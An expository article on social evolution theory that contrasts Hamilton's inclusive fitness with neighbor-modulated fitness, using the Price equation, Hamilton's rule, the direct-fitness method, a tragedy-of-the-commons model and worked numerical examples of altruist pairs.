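# Inclusive Fitness and Neighbor-Modulated Fitness: Two Ways of Accounting for Social Selection

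## Background: altruism, gene frequencies and one population counted twice

Inclusive fitness and neighbor-modulated fitness are two measures of reproductive success. Biologists use them to calculate how natural selection acts on social behavior, which is behavior that changes how many offspring another organism has. Neighbor-modulated fitness is an individual's own reproductive success, including the effects of its neighbors' behavior. Inclusive fitness is an individual's baseline reproduction plus the effects of its behavior on itself and on others, with each effect multiplied by relatedness, a measure of genetic resemblance. The biologist William Hamilton introduced both measures in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964).

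Hamilton was trying to explain traits that, on average, put the individuals that have them at a disadvantage. Almost none of the mathematical models of natural selection then available allowed for such traits, yet animals have them. Worker bees, for example, die defending their hives. *Inclusive Fitness Theory from Darwin to Hamilton* (Dugatkin, 2007) begins the history of the subject with Darwin and treats these bees as the extreme case of animal altruism. Altruism here means behavior that lowers the reproduction of the individual performing it and raises someone else's, whatever the motive. A gene for such behavior seems bound to disappear, because its carriers reproduce less as a result of helping, while any neighbor can benefit whether or not it carries the gene. The problem is to explain how such a gene could become more common.

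Hamilton began with parental care, which older models could already account for. A parent that devotes food and effort to its existing young, rather than to its own survival, may end up with more surviving offspring. A gene for care then spreads because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton pointed out that little in this reasoning depends on parenthood. A full sibling also has a one-half chance of carrying a copy, and a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance. He added that chances to help siblings, cousins and nephews must arise far more often than chances to help grandchildren. A general theory therefore had to cover effects on all kinds of relatives.

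The actor in a social effect is the individual whose behavior causes it, and the recipient is the individual whose reproduction changes. Taylor, Wild and Gardner, in *Direct fitness or inclusive fitness*, add that an actor matters for its phenotype (what it does) and a recipient for its genotype (the genes it carries), because the recipient's reproduction passes genes on. A mother feeding her young is both actor and recipient, because she gives the care and bears its cost, while the young are only recipients.

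### The Price equation

A gene spreads when its frequency in the population rises. Price (1970) found a very compact formula for that change. Let *p* be the frequency of the gene within one individual: 1 or 0 for an organism with a single set of genes, and possibly ½ for an organism with two sets. Let *w* be the individual's fitness, meaning the number of offspring it contributes to the next generation. Write p̄ and w̄ for the population averages. Then

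Δp̄ = Cov(*w*, *p*) / w̄

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring, and negative when they tend to have fewer. The gene's frequency among the offspring is the average of *p* over the parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, which is the mean of *wp* divided by w̄. Subtracting the old frequency p̄ gives the change in frequency, which equals the covariance divided by mean fitness.

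This short form assumes that offspring carry the gene, on average, at the same frequency as their parents. Mutation would break this assumption, as would a gene that passes into more than half of the eggs or sperm of a parent with one copy. The full equation has a second term for such cases.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone and yields no predictions without a model of how fitness depends on behavior. It is still useful for thinking about altruism because fitness, *w*, is an individual's offspring count from all causes, including help from others. A gene for a behavior that reduces the actor's offspring count can therefore covary positively with fitness if its carriers also receive enough extra help.

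### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Whether carriers do receive extra help depends on relatedness, written *r*. In 1964 Hamilton took *r* from the family tree. It was the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are "identical by descent", i.e. copies of the same ancestral gene: one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for first cousins. Biologists now usually define it statistically, as Birch (2016) does in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness*:

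*r* = Cov(*p* of recipient, *p* of actor) / Var(*p* of actor)

Relatedness is the slope of the line that best predicts the recipient's genotype from the actor's. A value of zero means that an actor's partner is no more likely to carry the gene than a random member of the population. Gardner notes that the value can also be negative, when partners resemble each other less than random members of the population do.

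The statistical definition of relatedness is broader than the genealogical one because it includes any genetic similarity between actor and recipient, whatever its origin, although in practice the source is usually common ancestry (Birch and Okasha, 2015, *Kin Selection and Its Critics*). The similarity also has to be at the right place in the genome. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) describes an altruist whose partner resembles it genetically in other respects but lacks the gene for altruism. Within that pair, the altruist loses out.

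Hamilton's rule combines relatedness with the costs and benefits of the behavior. A social behavior is favored by selection when

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the actor, both in units of offspring. The rule drops out of the Price equation in one step if the effects on fitness simply add up. Suppose an individual's fitness is a baseline, minus *c* if it is an altruist, plus *b* if its partner is one. Putting this into the covariance gives

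w̄ Δp̄ = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*p*)

The variance is positive as long as the population contains both types, so the gene becomes more common exactly when *rb* − *c* is above zero.

Hamilton stated the condition as a ratio. The gain to others divided by the loss to the actor must exceed 1/*r*, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost for a full sibling and more than eight times the cost for a first cousin. In his model, nobody would die to save one other individual, but anybody would die to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins. J. B. S. Haldane, an earlier geneticist, is said to have made much the same joke.

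How general Hamilton's rule is depends on what *b* and *c* stand for, and a good deal of the disagreement in the field comes from confusing their possible meanings. Birch and Okasha distinguish three versions of the rule. If *b* and *c* are the fixed payoffs of a particular model, the rule is exact when payoffs are additive and can fail when they aren't. If they are regression coefficients calculated from the whole population, the rule always holds, but critics such as Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson object that it then explains nothing. The third version, which most working theorists use, is an approximation that is accurate when selection is weak.

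The argument continues. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that a formula can be true of every population and still contain coefficients that misdescribe how fitness works in a particular one. But he reports a consensus that the classical rule works where effects are linear and independent of one another, as they are in the example below.

### Two measures in one paper

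Hamilton began his model by writing an individual's fitness as a sum of three parts: one basic unit of reproduction, the effect of its own genotype, and the total effect of its neighbors. He called this fitness "neighbour modulated". He wrote that the usual procedure would be to find a formula for each genotype's neighbour-modulated fitness and then see which genotype did best.

He expected the formula to be "rather unwieldy". To calculate what an individual gets from, say, its brother, one has to know how likely the brother is to have each possible genotype. In an organism with two copies of every gene, this requires the separate probabilities that the brother shares both copies, one copy or neither, as well as the gene frequencies in the population. A single coefficient of relatedness is not enough. One then has to repeat the calculation for every other kind of relative.

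Hamilton therefore credited each effect instead to the individual that caused it, and split it into two portions. A fraction *r* of the effect falls on copies of the actor's own genes. The remaining 1 − *r* falls on other genes, which are on average a representative sample of those already in the population, so only the first portion can change a gene's frequency. This method needed only the single number *r* for each relative. Hamilton called the resulting quantity inclusive fitness and spent the rest of the paper developing it. It is still the better known of his two measures, but Birch notes that by the mid-1990s neighbor-modulated fitness had become a full rival, and many theorists now prefer it.

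### Eight hundred pairs

An invented population of 1,600 organisms can illustrate both calculations. Each organism has one set of genes and reproduces asexually, so its offspring are all of its own type. The organisms live in 800 pairs, made up of 300 pairs of altruists, 200 mixed pairs and 300 pairs of non-altruists. There are therefore 800 altruists and 800 non-altruists, and the gene for altruism has a frequency of one-half.

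An individual that neither gives nor receives help has 5 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring (*c* = 1) and its partner gains 4 (*b* = 4), whatever type the partner is.

Of the 800 altruists, 600 (3/4) have an altruist as partner, compared with 200 (1/4) of the 800 non-altruists. With only two types, the slope in the definition of *r* is the difference between these proportions, so relatedness is *r* = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Hamilton's rule is satisfied, since *rb* = 2 is greater than *c* = 1.

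The recipient-centered count, neighbor-modulated fitness, asks how many offspring each individual actually has.

| Individual | Partner | Number of individuals | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Altruist | 600 | 5 − 1 + 4 = 8 |
| Altruist | Non-altruist | 200 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Non-altruist | Altruist | 200 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Non-altruist | Non-altruist | 600 | 5 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist has 4 offspring and its partner has 9. But most altruists are paired with other altruists. An altruist receives help three times out of four, which adds 3 offspring on average, so its mean output is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7. A non-altruist receives help one time in four, which adds 1 offspring on average, so its mean output is 5 + 1 = 6, one fewer than the altruist's.

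The Price equation converts this lead into a change in gene frequency by dividing the covariance between fitness and carrying the gene, 1/4, by mean fitness, 6.5. The result is 1/26, or a little under four percentage points. Counting the offspring gives the same result. Altruists leave 5,600 of the 10,400 offspring, so the gene's frequency rises from 50 percent to about 53.8 percent.

Inclusive fitness counts from the actor's side, excluding the offspring an individual gains from its partner's help and adding those its own help adds to its partner's output, multiplied by *r*. An altruist starts from 5, loses 1, and gets credit for half of the 4 it adds to its partner's output, which gives 5 − 1 + 2 = 6. A non-altruist gives no help and stays at 5, so altruists are again ahead by 1.

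The neighbor-modulated fitnesses are 7 and 6, while the inclusive fitnesses are 6 and 5. They differ because each altruist adds 4 offspring to its partner's output, but the inclusive fitness count keeps only 2 of them. The other 2 belong to what Hamilton called the "diluting effect", the part of the help that falls on genes in the proportions the population already has. Over 800 altruists this comes to 1,600 offspring, or one for each member of the population. Adding 1 to each type's inclusive fitness therefore gives 7 and 6.

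The missing offspring are spread evenly over both types, so they cannot change which type gains, but they do affect how fast it gains. The mean of the two inclusive fitnesses is 5.5, and dividing the covariance by 5.5 would give a change of 1/22, which is too large. Hamilton stated explicitly that the divisor must include all the effects that occur during the generation under either method, so the correct divisor here is 6.5.

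The two counts also give the same gap when altruism is selected against. Suppose the same 1,600 individuals pair up at random, forming 200 pairs of altruists, 400 mixed pairs and 200 pairs of non-altruists. Half of each type now has an altruist for a partner, and *r* is zero. The recipient-centered count gives altruists 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 and non-altruists 5 + 2 = 7. The actor-centered count gives altruists 5 − 1 + 0 = 4 and non-altruists 5. Altruists are behind by 1 in both counts, so the gene declines.

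The two counts always agree when effects add up in this way, and a general proof extends this result well beyond pairs. But the two numbers for an altruist in the original population measure different things. Seven is the average number of offspring an altruist has, which a field biologist could find by counting. Six can't be found that way because it leaves out some of the altruist's own offspring and includes a share of its partner's. If both counts predict the same change in the population, does it matter which one a biologist uses?

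## Counting from the recipient: neighbor-modulated fitness and Taylor and Frank's method

The choice of count matters when building a mathematical model, because one is often much easier to set up than the other. Hamilton had set aside the recipient-centered count as unwieldy, but it turned out to be the more convenient of the two once theorists had a general method for it.

In this count, relatedness (*r*) measures how much more often carriers of the gene meet helpers than non-carriers do, and no offspring are multiplied by it. In the 800 pairs, carrying the gene raised an organism's chance of having a helper by one-half, which added 2 offspring on average, while helping took away 1.

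Frank (1998), in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, describes this in terms of prediction. Suppose a gene raises its carrier's tendency to cooperate by a small amount *x*, and the carrier has *Cx* fewer offspring as a result. If carriers tend to meet cooperators, the partner's tendency to cooperate will be higher than usual by *rx* on average, where *r* is the slope of the line that predicts a partner's behavior from one's own genotype. The carrier then gains *rxB* offspring from its partner, and the gene spreads if *rB* > *C*. This is Hamilton's rule again, but the derivation does not refer to kinship, and it would hold even if the partner belonged to another species.

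### The direct-fitness method

The organisms in the 800 pairs either helped or didn't, but many social traits vary by degree, such as how much of a shared food supply an animal takes. For such traits, biologists usually look for an evolutionarily stable value, written *x*\*. If everyone in the population has the value *x*\*, a rare individual with a slightly different value has lower fitness.

When fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, one can find *x*\* by differentiating fitness with respect to the trait and looking for the point where the slope is zero. Social traits make this harder because fitness also depends on the neighbors, and an individual with an unusual gene is likely to have relatives nearby with the same gene. Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to Make a Kin Selection Model*, showed that simple differentiation can still be used in such cases, where theorists had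 generally thought they needed special techniques such as the Price equation.

Their derivation starts from a population in which everyone has the trait value *x*\*. Pick one copy of the gene at random, and change it and all the copies that share its recent ancestry, so that they now code for a slightly different value *x*. Consider an individual that carries the changed gene. Let *y* be its own trait and *z* the average trait of its group, and write its fitness as a function *W*(*y*, *z*). Both *y* and *z* may change with *x*, so the chain rule gives

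d*W*/d*x* = (∂*W*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*) + (∂*W*/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*x*)

The partial derivative ∂*W*/∂*y* of the fitness function is the effect of the individual's own trait on its fitness when the group average stays fixed. The partial derivative ∂*W*/∂*z* is the effect of the group average on the individual's fitness when its own trait stays fixed.

The other two factors are less straightforward. The group's trait isn't strictly a function of one member's gene, because some carriers happen to have many fellow carriers around them and others have few. Taylor and Frank therefore replace d*y*/d*x* and d*z*/d*x* with regression slopes, which give the average change in each trait per unit change in the gene's value. Dividing the whole expression by the first slope leaves

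∂*W*/∂*y* + *R* ∂*W*/∂*z*, where *R* = Cov(*z*, *x*) / Cov(*y*, *x*)

*R*, the relatedness between the individual and its group, measures how much the group's trait changes, on average, when the individual's own trait changes by one unit for genetic reasons. Selection raises the trait when the expression is positive and lowers it when the expression is negative. Setting the expression to zero at *y* = *z* = *x*\* and solving for *x*\* gives a candidate for the stable value.

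The 800 pairs provide a test. Let *y* be an individual's probability of helping and *z* its partner's, so that *W* = 5 − *y* + 4*z*. The partial derivatives are −1 and 4. With *R* = 1/2, the expression is −1 + 2 = 1, which is the altruists' lead in the earlier count. It is positive at every level of helping, so helping increases until everyone helps.

For a costly form of help, −∂*W*/∂*y* is the marginal cost to the individual and ∂*W*/∂*z* is the marginal benefit of having helpful neighbors, so the expression is Hamilton's rule for a small change in behavior. Unlike *b* and *c* in the pairs, these costs and benefits can vary with the level of the trait, so the expression can reach zero at an intermediate level.

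Taylor and Frank argue that replacing derivatives with regression slopes is reasonable when the mutation has a small effect, and they check this against the Price equation. Fitting a regression of fitness on *y* and *z*, then taking the covariance of both sides with the gene's value, gives an expression of the same form as theirs, with regression coefficients in place of the partial derivatives. Dividing it by mean fitness gives Price's formula for the change in the gene. This version doesn't require small effects, but it requires that the gene influence fitness only through *y* and *z*.

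### The commons model

Frank illustrates the method with a model of a group that shares a limited resource. Each member can increase its share by being more competitive, but competitive groups waste or exhaust what they have. Let *y* be an individual's competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *z* the average for its group, including itself. Fitness is

*W* = (*y*/*z*)(1 − *z*)

The first factor is the individual's share relative to the other members. The second is the group's productivity, which falls as average competitiveness rises. An individual does best by being competitive in a restrained group. Since every member is in the same position, the group may overuse its resource, which is known as the tragedy of the commons. Frank traces the economic argument to William Forster Lloyd in 1833.

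Multiplying out gives *W* = *y*/*z* − *y*, so the two partial derivatives are

∂*W*/∂*y* = 1/*z* − 1

∂*W*/∂*z* = −*y*/*z*²

Setting *y* = *z* = *z*\* and applying the method gives

(1 − *z*\*)/*z*\* − *R*/*z*\* = 0

and therefore *z*\* = 1 − *R*. In a population at this value everyone has the same competitiveness, so *y*/*z* is 1 and each individual's fitness is 1 − *z*\*, which equals *R*.

| Relatedness to the group, *R* | Stable competitiveness, *z*\* | Fitness at that value |
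|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows are limits. At *R* = 0, individuals compete until nothing is left. At *R* = 1, competitiveness falls toward zero, though the formula is undefined when competitiveness is exactly zero because it would divide zero by zero.

*R* includes an individual's relatedness to itself, because its own trait is part of the group average. In a group of *n* members, *R* is 1/*n* plus (*n* − 1)/*n* times the average relatedness to the others. Four unrelated members therefore have *R* = 1/4, and their stable competitiveness is 3/4. They stop short of total exhaustion because each one bears a quarter of the damage it does to the group's productivity.

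A slope of zero could also mark a minimum, so the solution needs checking. When *R* = 1/2, the stable value should be 1/2, and the normal fitness is 0.5. A mutant with competitiveness 0.6 is 0.1 above normal, so its group is on average 0.05 above normal, at 0.55. Its fitness is (0.6/0.55) × 0.45, or about 0.491. A mutant at 0.4 has a group average of 0.45 and a fitness of about 0.489. Both do worse than 0.5. If the first mutant's group had stayed at 0.5, its fitness would have been 0.6 and its gene would have spread, so the association with other mutants holds competitiveness down.

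The population also has to be able to reach the stable value. At any common level *z*, the sign of (1 − *z* − *R*)/*z* gives the direction of selection. It is positive when *z* is below 1 − *R* and negative when *z* is above it, so selection on small mutations moves the population toward 1 − *R* from either side.

The model comes from work on parasites and on the origin of cells. Frank, in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites* (1994), considered primitive cells that each contained several strands of genetic material. A strand that copied itself faster than its neighbors would take over more of the cell, but it would also slow the cell's own reproduction. Parasites sharing a host face much the same tradeoff, and the damage they do to the host is called virulence. Frank reached *z*\* = 1 − *R* by splitting the Price equation into selection among hosts, which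 favors restraint, and selection within hosts, which favors competition, and finding where the two cancel. He did not use the direct-fitness method, which he and Taylor had yet to publish.

He also ran computer simulations, typically of 1,000 cells over 30,000 generations, with various rates and sizes of mutation. Competitiveness usually settled within about 0.01 of 1 minus the measured relatedness. The simulations used the same fitness function as the equations, so this agreement supports the derivation but provides little evidence about real parasites.

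In a version where strands sometimes move between cells, Frank could also calculate relatedness itself. If each cell starts with *k* strands and a fraction *m* of them are immigrants, then

*R* = 1 / [*k* − (*k* − 1)(1 − *m*)²]

When one strand in ten is an immigrant, cells that start with 4 strands have a relatedness of about 0.64 and a stable competitiveness of about 0.36. For cells that start with 16 strands, the figures are about 0.26 and 0.74. Starting each generation from a small sample thus keeps competition down, and Frank suggests that this may be why most animals pass through a single-celled stage. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank 2025) derives a series of extended models from the commons model.

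### Worked problems and the appeal of the method

Taylor and Frank solve four problems in the 1996 paper. One is a slightly more general commons model, in which group productivity falls as 1 − *cz* and the solution is *cy*\* = 1 − *R*. The other three concern how many offspring a mother should send away from home, how she should divide her investment between sons and daughters, and when young animals should help their mothers.

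The dispersal problem shows why theorists took to the method. On each patch of habitat live *N* asexual females with many offspring. A mother sends away a fraction *y* of hers, and a fraction *c* of these die on the way. The survivors compete for breeding places on other patches, while the offspring that stayed compete at home. Let *z* be the average dispersal rate on the mother's patch and *y*\* the rate in the rest of the population. Her fitness is

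*W* = (1 − *y*)/[1 − *z* + (1 − *c*)*y*\*] + (1 − *c*)*y*/(1 − *cy*\*)

The first term counts the offspring that stay, and the second counts those that leave. Each denominator measures how much competition those offspring face. The patch average *z* appears only in the first term because a mother's neighbors affect competition only on her own patch.

Differentiating and substituting *R* gives *y*\* = (*R* − *c*)/(*R* − *c*²). For a patch with a single mother, *R* is 1 and this simplifies to 1/(1 + *c*). She should send away more than half of her offspring even if nine out of ten die on the way, because those that stay mostly take breeding places from one another.

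With more than one mother on a patch, *R* depends on the dispersal rate, so finding both requires a second equation. If half of the dispersers die, the stable dispersal rate is 67 percent for one mother per patch and about 42 percent for two.

An actor-centered calculation reaches the same answer, but the modeler has to trace the effects of competition explicitly. Keeping one more offspring at home displaces another offspring, which may be a relative, and the calculation has to include that loss, weighted by the actor's relatedness to the displaced offspring. In the direct-fitness method, the denominators already account for this loss. Taylor and Frank call accounting for competition an essential and tricky part of inclusive fitness arguments. In their sex-allocation problem, an extra daughter displaces other daughters along with their mates, and they say it isn't at all easy to find the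 right expression from the actor's side alone.

This approach is attractive because one can write down an ordinary fitness function, much as one would for a trait with no social effects, and differentiate it. Even so, Taylor and colleagues noted that most biologists were still reasoning in terms of inclusive fitness in 2007. One reason they give is that biologists like to imagine an organism choosing its behavior. Neighbor-modulated fitness fits that picture less well because it includes help that the organism doesn't control.

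Taylor and Frank's method gives the direction of selection and the equilibrium for mutations of small effect. It doesn't give the number of generations a population needs to reach that equilibrium, and *R* has to come from a separate calculation or from data. Frank also advises against testing such models by looking for an exact match with a predicted value, since several theories may predict the same number and the quantities are hard to measure. He prefers to test them by comparison. For example, if parasites in one host population are more closely related than those in another, the commons model implies less competition among them, and a biologist can look for that difference without knowing either value precisely.

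### Juveniles, adults and reproductive value

So far, we have counted every individual equally. When a behavior affects both juveniles and adults, the two need different weights, because a juvenile may die before it breeds. Population geneticists weight each individual by its reproductive value, which is its expected contribution to the distant future of the population. R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in 1930, comparing the birth of a child to a loan and the birth of that child's offspring to the repayment.

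For each class *j* of individuals, let *u*ⱼ be its frequency in the population and *v*ⱼ the reproductive value of one member. The product *c*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ*v*ⱼ is the reproductive value of the whole class. When these products are scaled to sum to 1, *c*ⱼ is the probability that a gene picked at random in the distant future descends from a member of class *j* today. In bees and ants, for example, males have one set of genes and females two, so the class values are two-thirds for females and one-third for males, however many of each are alive.

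To use the direct-fitness method with several classes, one writes a separate fitness function *W*ⱼ for each class of recipient, scaled so that all classes have the same fitness before any mutation. The quantity to differentiate is then

*W* = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*W*ⱼ

Each class has its own relatedness to the actors. (If one instead scales each class's fitness to its reproductive value, the right weights are the frequencies *u*ⱼ. Taylor and colleagues warn that papers differ on this and that the difference causes confusion.)

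The weights are calculated once, for the population without the mutation, and then held constant. Taylor and Frank show that fixed weights give the right direction of selection when mutations are small, even though a gene that changes survival also changes how its carriers are spread over the classes. The proper measure of a rare gene's success is the rate at which its copies multiply once they have settled into stable proportions among the classes. Taylor and Frank prove that a small mutation raises or lowers this rate exactly when it raises or lowers the weighted sum.

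Their problem of young animals helping their mothers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose each adult is a parent of 4 surviving juveniles a year and gets credit for 2, because it supplies half the genes of each. A juvenile has a one-quarter chance of becoming an adult the next year, and an adult has a one-half chance of surviving the year. The population then stays the same size, with two juveniles for every adult. Because a juvenile can contribute only by becoming an adult, and has a one-quarter chance of doing so, an adult's reproductive value is four times a juvenile's.

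Suppose a juvenile gives up a fraction *c* of its own fitness to raise its mother's fitness by a fraction *b*, and their relatedness is one-half. In units of one juvenile's reproductive value, the loss is *c* and the gain, weighted by relatedness, is 4*b* × 1/2 = 2*b*, so helping spreads whenever *c* is less than 2*b*. Without the reproductive-value weights, the condition would be *c* less than *b*/2, which is four times too strict.

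If the help lets the mother have more young but doesn't improve her survival, she has 4*b* extra juveniles, each worth 1. If her mate is unrelated to the helper, these juveniles are the helper's half-siblings, with a relatedness of one-quarter. The benefit is then *b*, so helping spreads only when *c* is less than *b*. This is half the earlier benefit because half of an adult's reproductive value lies in its chance of living another year.

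Taylor and Frank handle such cases by treating everyone alive next year as an offspring of someone alive this year. A female who leaves five young and has a probability *s* of surviving counts as having died and left five newborns and *s* older females. They also answer a common worry that these models should credit a young helper with the help its own offspring will later give. They say the calculation can omit the altered behavior of later generations when selection is weak.

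### Several traits and several kinds of partner

The 1996 method treats one trait at a time and assumes that all the actors belong to a single class. Frank (1997), in *Multivariate Analysis of Correlated Selection and Kin Selection, with an ESS Maximization Method*, removed both restrictions. His general expression is

d*W*/d*g*′ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ Σⱼ (∂*W*ᵢ/∂*z*ᵢⱼ)(d*z*ᵢⱼ/d*g*′ᵢ)

The outer sum runs over the classes of recipient, weighted by reproductive value as before. The inner sum runs over all the traits that affect a recipient in class *i*, which might be its own traits, its mother's or those of unrelated neighbors. The symbol *g*′ stands for the genetic value that a recipient passes on to its offspring, so the last factor measures how closely each trait is associated with that value.

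Frank argues that "relatedness" had been used for two things. One is the correlation between an individual's behavior and that of its partners, which affects how many offspring the individual has. The other is how faithfully those offspring carry its genes.

He separates them in a model of sex ratios. Several mothers lay their eggs on an isolated patch, and their offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Let *y* be the proportion of sons in one mother's brood and *z* the average proportion on the patch. Her success through daughters is 1 − *y*. Her success through sons is (*y*/*z*)(1 − *z*), because her sons get a share *y*/*z* of the matings and 1 − *z* measures the supply of females. This is the commons function again, with sons as the competitors. The stable proportion of sons is

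*z*\* = *c*ₘ*r*ₘ(1 − *s*) / (*c*ₘ*r*ₘ + *c*_f *r*_f)

Here *r*ₘ and *r*_f measure how faithfully sons and daughters transmit their mother's genes, *c*ₘ and *c*_f are the reproductive values of the two sexes, and *s* is the association between one mother's sex ratio and the average on her patch. When sons and daughters are genetically equivalent, the formula reduces to (1 − *s*)/2. With two unrelated mothers, *s* = 1/2 because each makes up half of the average. Their broods should be one-quarter male. With very many unrelated mothers, *s* is close to zero and the sex ratio should be about even. A single mother has *s* = 1 and should produce only enough sons to mate with her daughters.

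The association *s* doesn't have to be genetic. If something in the local environment leads all the mothers on a patch to produce similar sex ratios, *s* rises and selection favors fewer sons, just as if the mothers were sisters. The measures of transmission, *r*ₘ and *r*_f, don't change.

Frank's other example involves two traits. Brian Charlesworth had devised a model in which siblings live in pairs and each may sacrifice itself to help the other. If *y* is one sibling's probability of sacrifice and *z* the other's, fitness is

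*W* = (1 − *y*)(1 + *bz*)

An individual must survive to benefit from the other's sacrifice. If everyone expresses a single trait in the same way, the stable probability of sacrifice is (*rb* − 1)/[*b*(1 + *r*)], where *r* is the relatedness between the two individuals and *b* is the benefit. For full siblings and a benefit of 4, this is only 1/6, and it never reaches 1/3 however large the benefit becomes. Genes that make sacrifice likely end up too often in pairs where both siblings die and neither benefits.

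The outcome can be very different if the behavior depends on an individual's role. Suppose one trait governs what the smaller sibling does and another governs what the larger one does. Selection can then lead to a state in which siblings in one role always sacrifice themselves and those in the other never do. It is sufficient that Hamilton's rule holds with a cost of 1 (*rb* > 1) and that the genetic correlation between the two traits is below (*rb* − 1)/(*b* + 1), which is 0.2 for full siblings and a benefit of 4. If the correlation is much stronger, a gene that makes small individuals sacrifice themselves tends to make large ones do so too, and the division of roles can't become complete.

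A negative correlation has the opposite effect, and a strong enough one can maintain sacrifice between unrelated partners. With a benefit of 4, the correlation must be below −0.2. Genes for sacrifice when small are then usually found together with genes for refusing it when large. The large individuals survive, receive the help and pass on both kinds of gene.

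## Counting from the actor: inclusive fitness

Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness, the actor-centered count, starts with the number of offspring an individual actually has and adjusts it in two steps. The first step removes "all components which can be considered as due to the individual's social environment", leaving the number of offspring it would have had if its neighbors had neither helped nor harmed it. The second step adds its effects, helpful or harmful, on each neighbor's reproduction, multiplied by the individual's relatedness to that neighbor.

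Both steps apply to a single organism. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) contrasts inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, a causal property of an individual, with Hamilton's rule, a statistical result about a population. In the 800 pairs, relatedness is one-half, and each altruist gives up 1 offspring to add 4 to its partner's output. The steps for these pairs go as follows.

| Individual | Partner | Actual offspring | After stripping | After augmenting |
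|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Altruist | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Altruist | Non-altruist | 4 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Non-altruist | Altruist | 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Non-altruist | Non-altruist | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An altruist has twice as many offspring with a helpful partner as with an unhelpful one, but its inclusive fitness is 6 in both cases.

### Counting the same offspring twice

Stripping removes the 4 extra offspring that an altruist has because of its altruistic partner's help, even though they carry the altruist's genes, because the partner already gets credit for them. If both individuals kept the credit, the calculation would count the same offspring twice, once as the parent's own and again, at half weight, as the result of the partner's help.

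Without stripping, the average altruist scores 9, with 7 for its own offspring and 2 for the help it gives, while the average non-altruist scores 6. This gap of 3 is three times the altruists' true lead because the benefit of altruism, *rb* = 2, is counted twice, once as credit for the help altruists give and once as the extra help they receive from one another.

An inflated gap is harmful mainly because it can have the wrong sign. Suppose altruists give up 2.5 offspring to help instead of 1. They then have 5 − 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 offspring on average, fewer than the non-altruists' 6, and their share of the population falls from 50 to about 47.8 percent in a generation. Yet the unstripped count is still higher for altruists, at 7.5 compared with 6. In this population, it is higher for altruists whenever they give up fewer than 4 offspring to help, a threshold that would be correct if partners were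 clones.

In *Sociobiology* (1975), E. O. Wilson defined inclusive fitness without removing the effects of others' behavior on an individual's own number of offspring, an error Alan Grafen pointed out in 1982. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, rework Grafen's example of a gene that reduces its carrier's offspring by *c* and gives the carrier's full siblings *b* extra offspring in total. The siblings often have the gene too, so a carrier receives *b*/2 on average in return. Also crediting the carrier with half of the help it gives makes the net benefit *b* − *c*, when it should be *b*/2 − *c*.

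The error is easier to miss when help comes back years later. In some species, young adults delay breeding to help raise others' offspring, and then acquire helpers of their own. Wild and West agree that this later help is a real benefit, but they count it in the inclusive fitness of the helpers who provide it. Population-genetic analysis confirms that also crediting it to the original helper overstates the advantage of helping.

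### Scott and Wild's procedure

John Maynard Smith called inclusive fitness "an absolute swine to calculate". Taylor and Frank had given modelers a systematic method for counting from the recipient's side, and *How to make an inclusive-fitness model* (Scott and Wild, 2023) aimed to provide one for the actor's side. Its procedure relies on the fact that a population's total reproductive value is fixed, and it needs neither differentiation nor a complete fitness function. Every gene in the distant future will descend from a gene in an individual alive today, so one individual can contribute a larger share only if others contribute less.

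Scott and Wild compare reproductive value to a pizza that diners divide according to how hungry they are. Suppose the actor, *i*, changes the size of its own slice and that of a recipient, *j*. These changes are the primary deviations. Because the pizza's size is fixed, the other slices must change by the same total amount in the opposite direction. This compensating change is the secondary deviation, and it falls on an individual *k*, who can represent the average member of a group of competitors.

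Let δᵢ and δⱼ be the primary deviations, as fractions of a normal slice. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the probability that a gene copy drawn at random from *i* and one drawn from *j* are identical by descent, and define *R*ᵢₖ in the same way. *R*ᵢᵢ is the same probability for two draws from the actor itself, which is 1 for an organism with one set of genes. The total effect is then

*R*ᵢᵢδᵢ + *R*ᵢⱼδⱼ − *R*ᵢₖ(δᵢ + δⱼ)

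and collecting terms gives

(*R*ᵢᵢ − *R*ᵢₖ)(δᵢ + *r*δⱼ), where *r* = (*R*ᵢⱼ − *R*ᵢₖ) / (*R*ᵢᵢ − *R*ᵢₖ)

The first bracket is positive as long as the actor shares more genes with itself than with its competitors. The sign of the whole expression therefore depends on δᵢ + *r*δⱼ, which Scott and Wild call the inclusive-fitness effect. Selection favors the behavior when this effect is positive.

In Scott and Wild's illustration, Alice, Bob and Carol get 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 times the normal slice. The deviations are +0.6, −0.8 and +0.2, which add up to zero. Suppose that Alice's behavior directly changed her own slice and Bob's, and that Carol got what was left. (The procedure assumes small changes, but large ones make the arithmetic easier to see.) Suppose also that each diner has one set of genes, and that *R* is one-half between Alice and Bob and zero between Alice and Carol. Then *r* is 1/2 and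 the inclusive-fitness effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so selection favors Alice's behavior.

If *R* between Alice and Carol is also one-half, *r* drops to zero and the effect becomes 0.6. Bob's loss no longer counts against Alice, because everything he loses goes either to Alice or to Carol, who is as closely related to her as he is.

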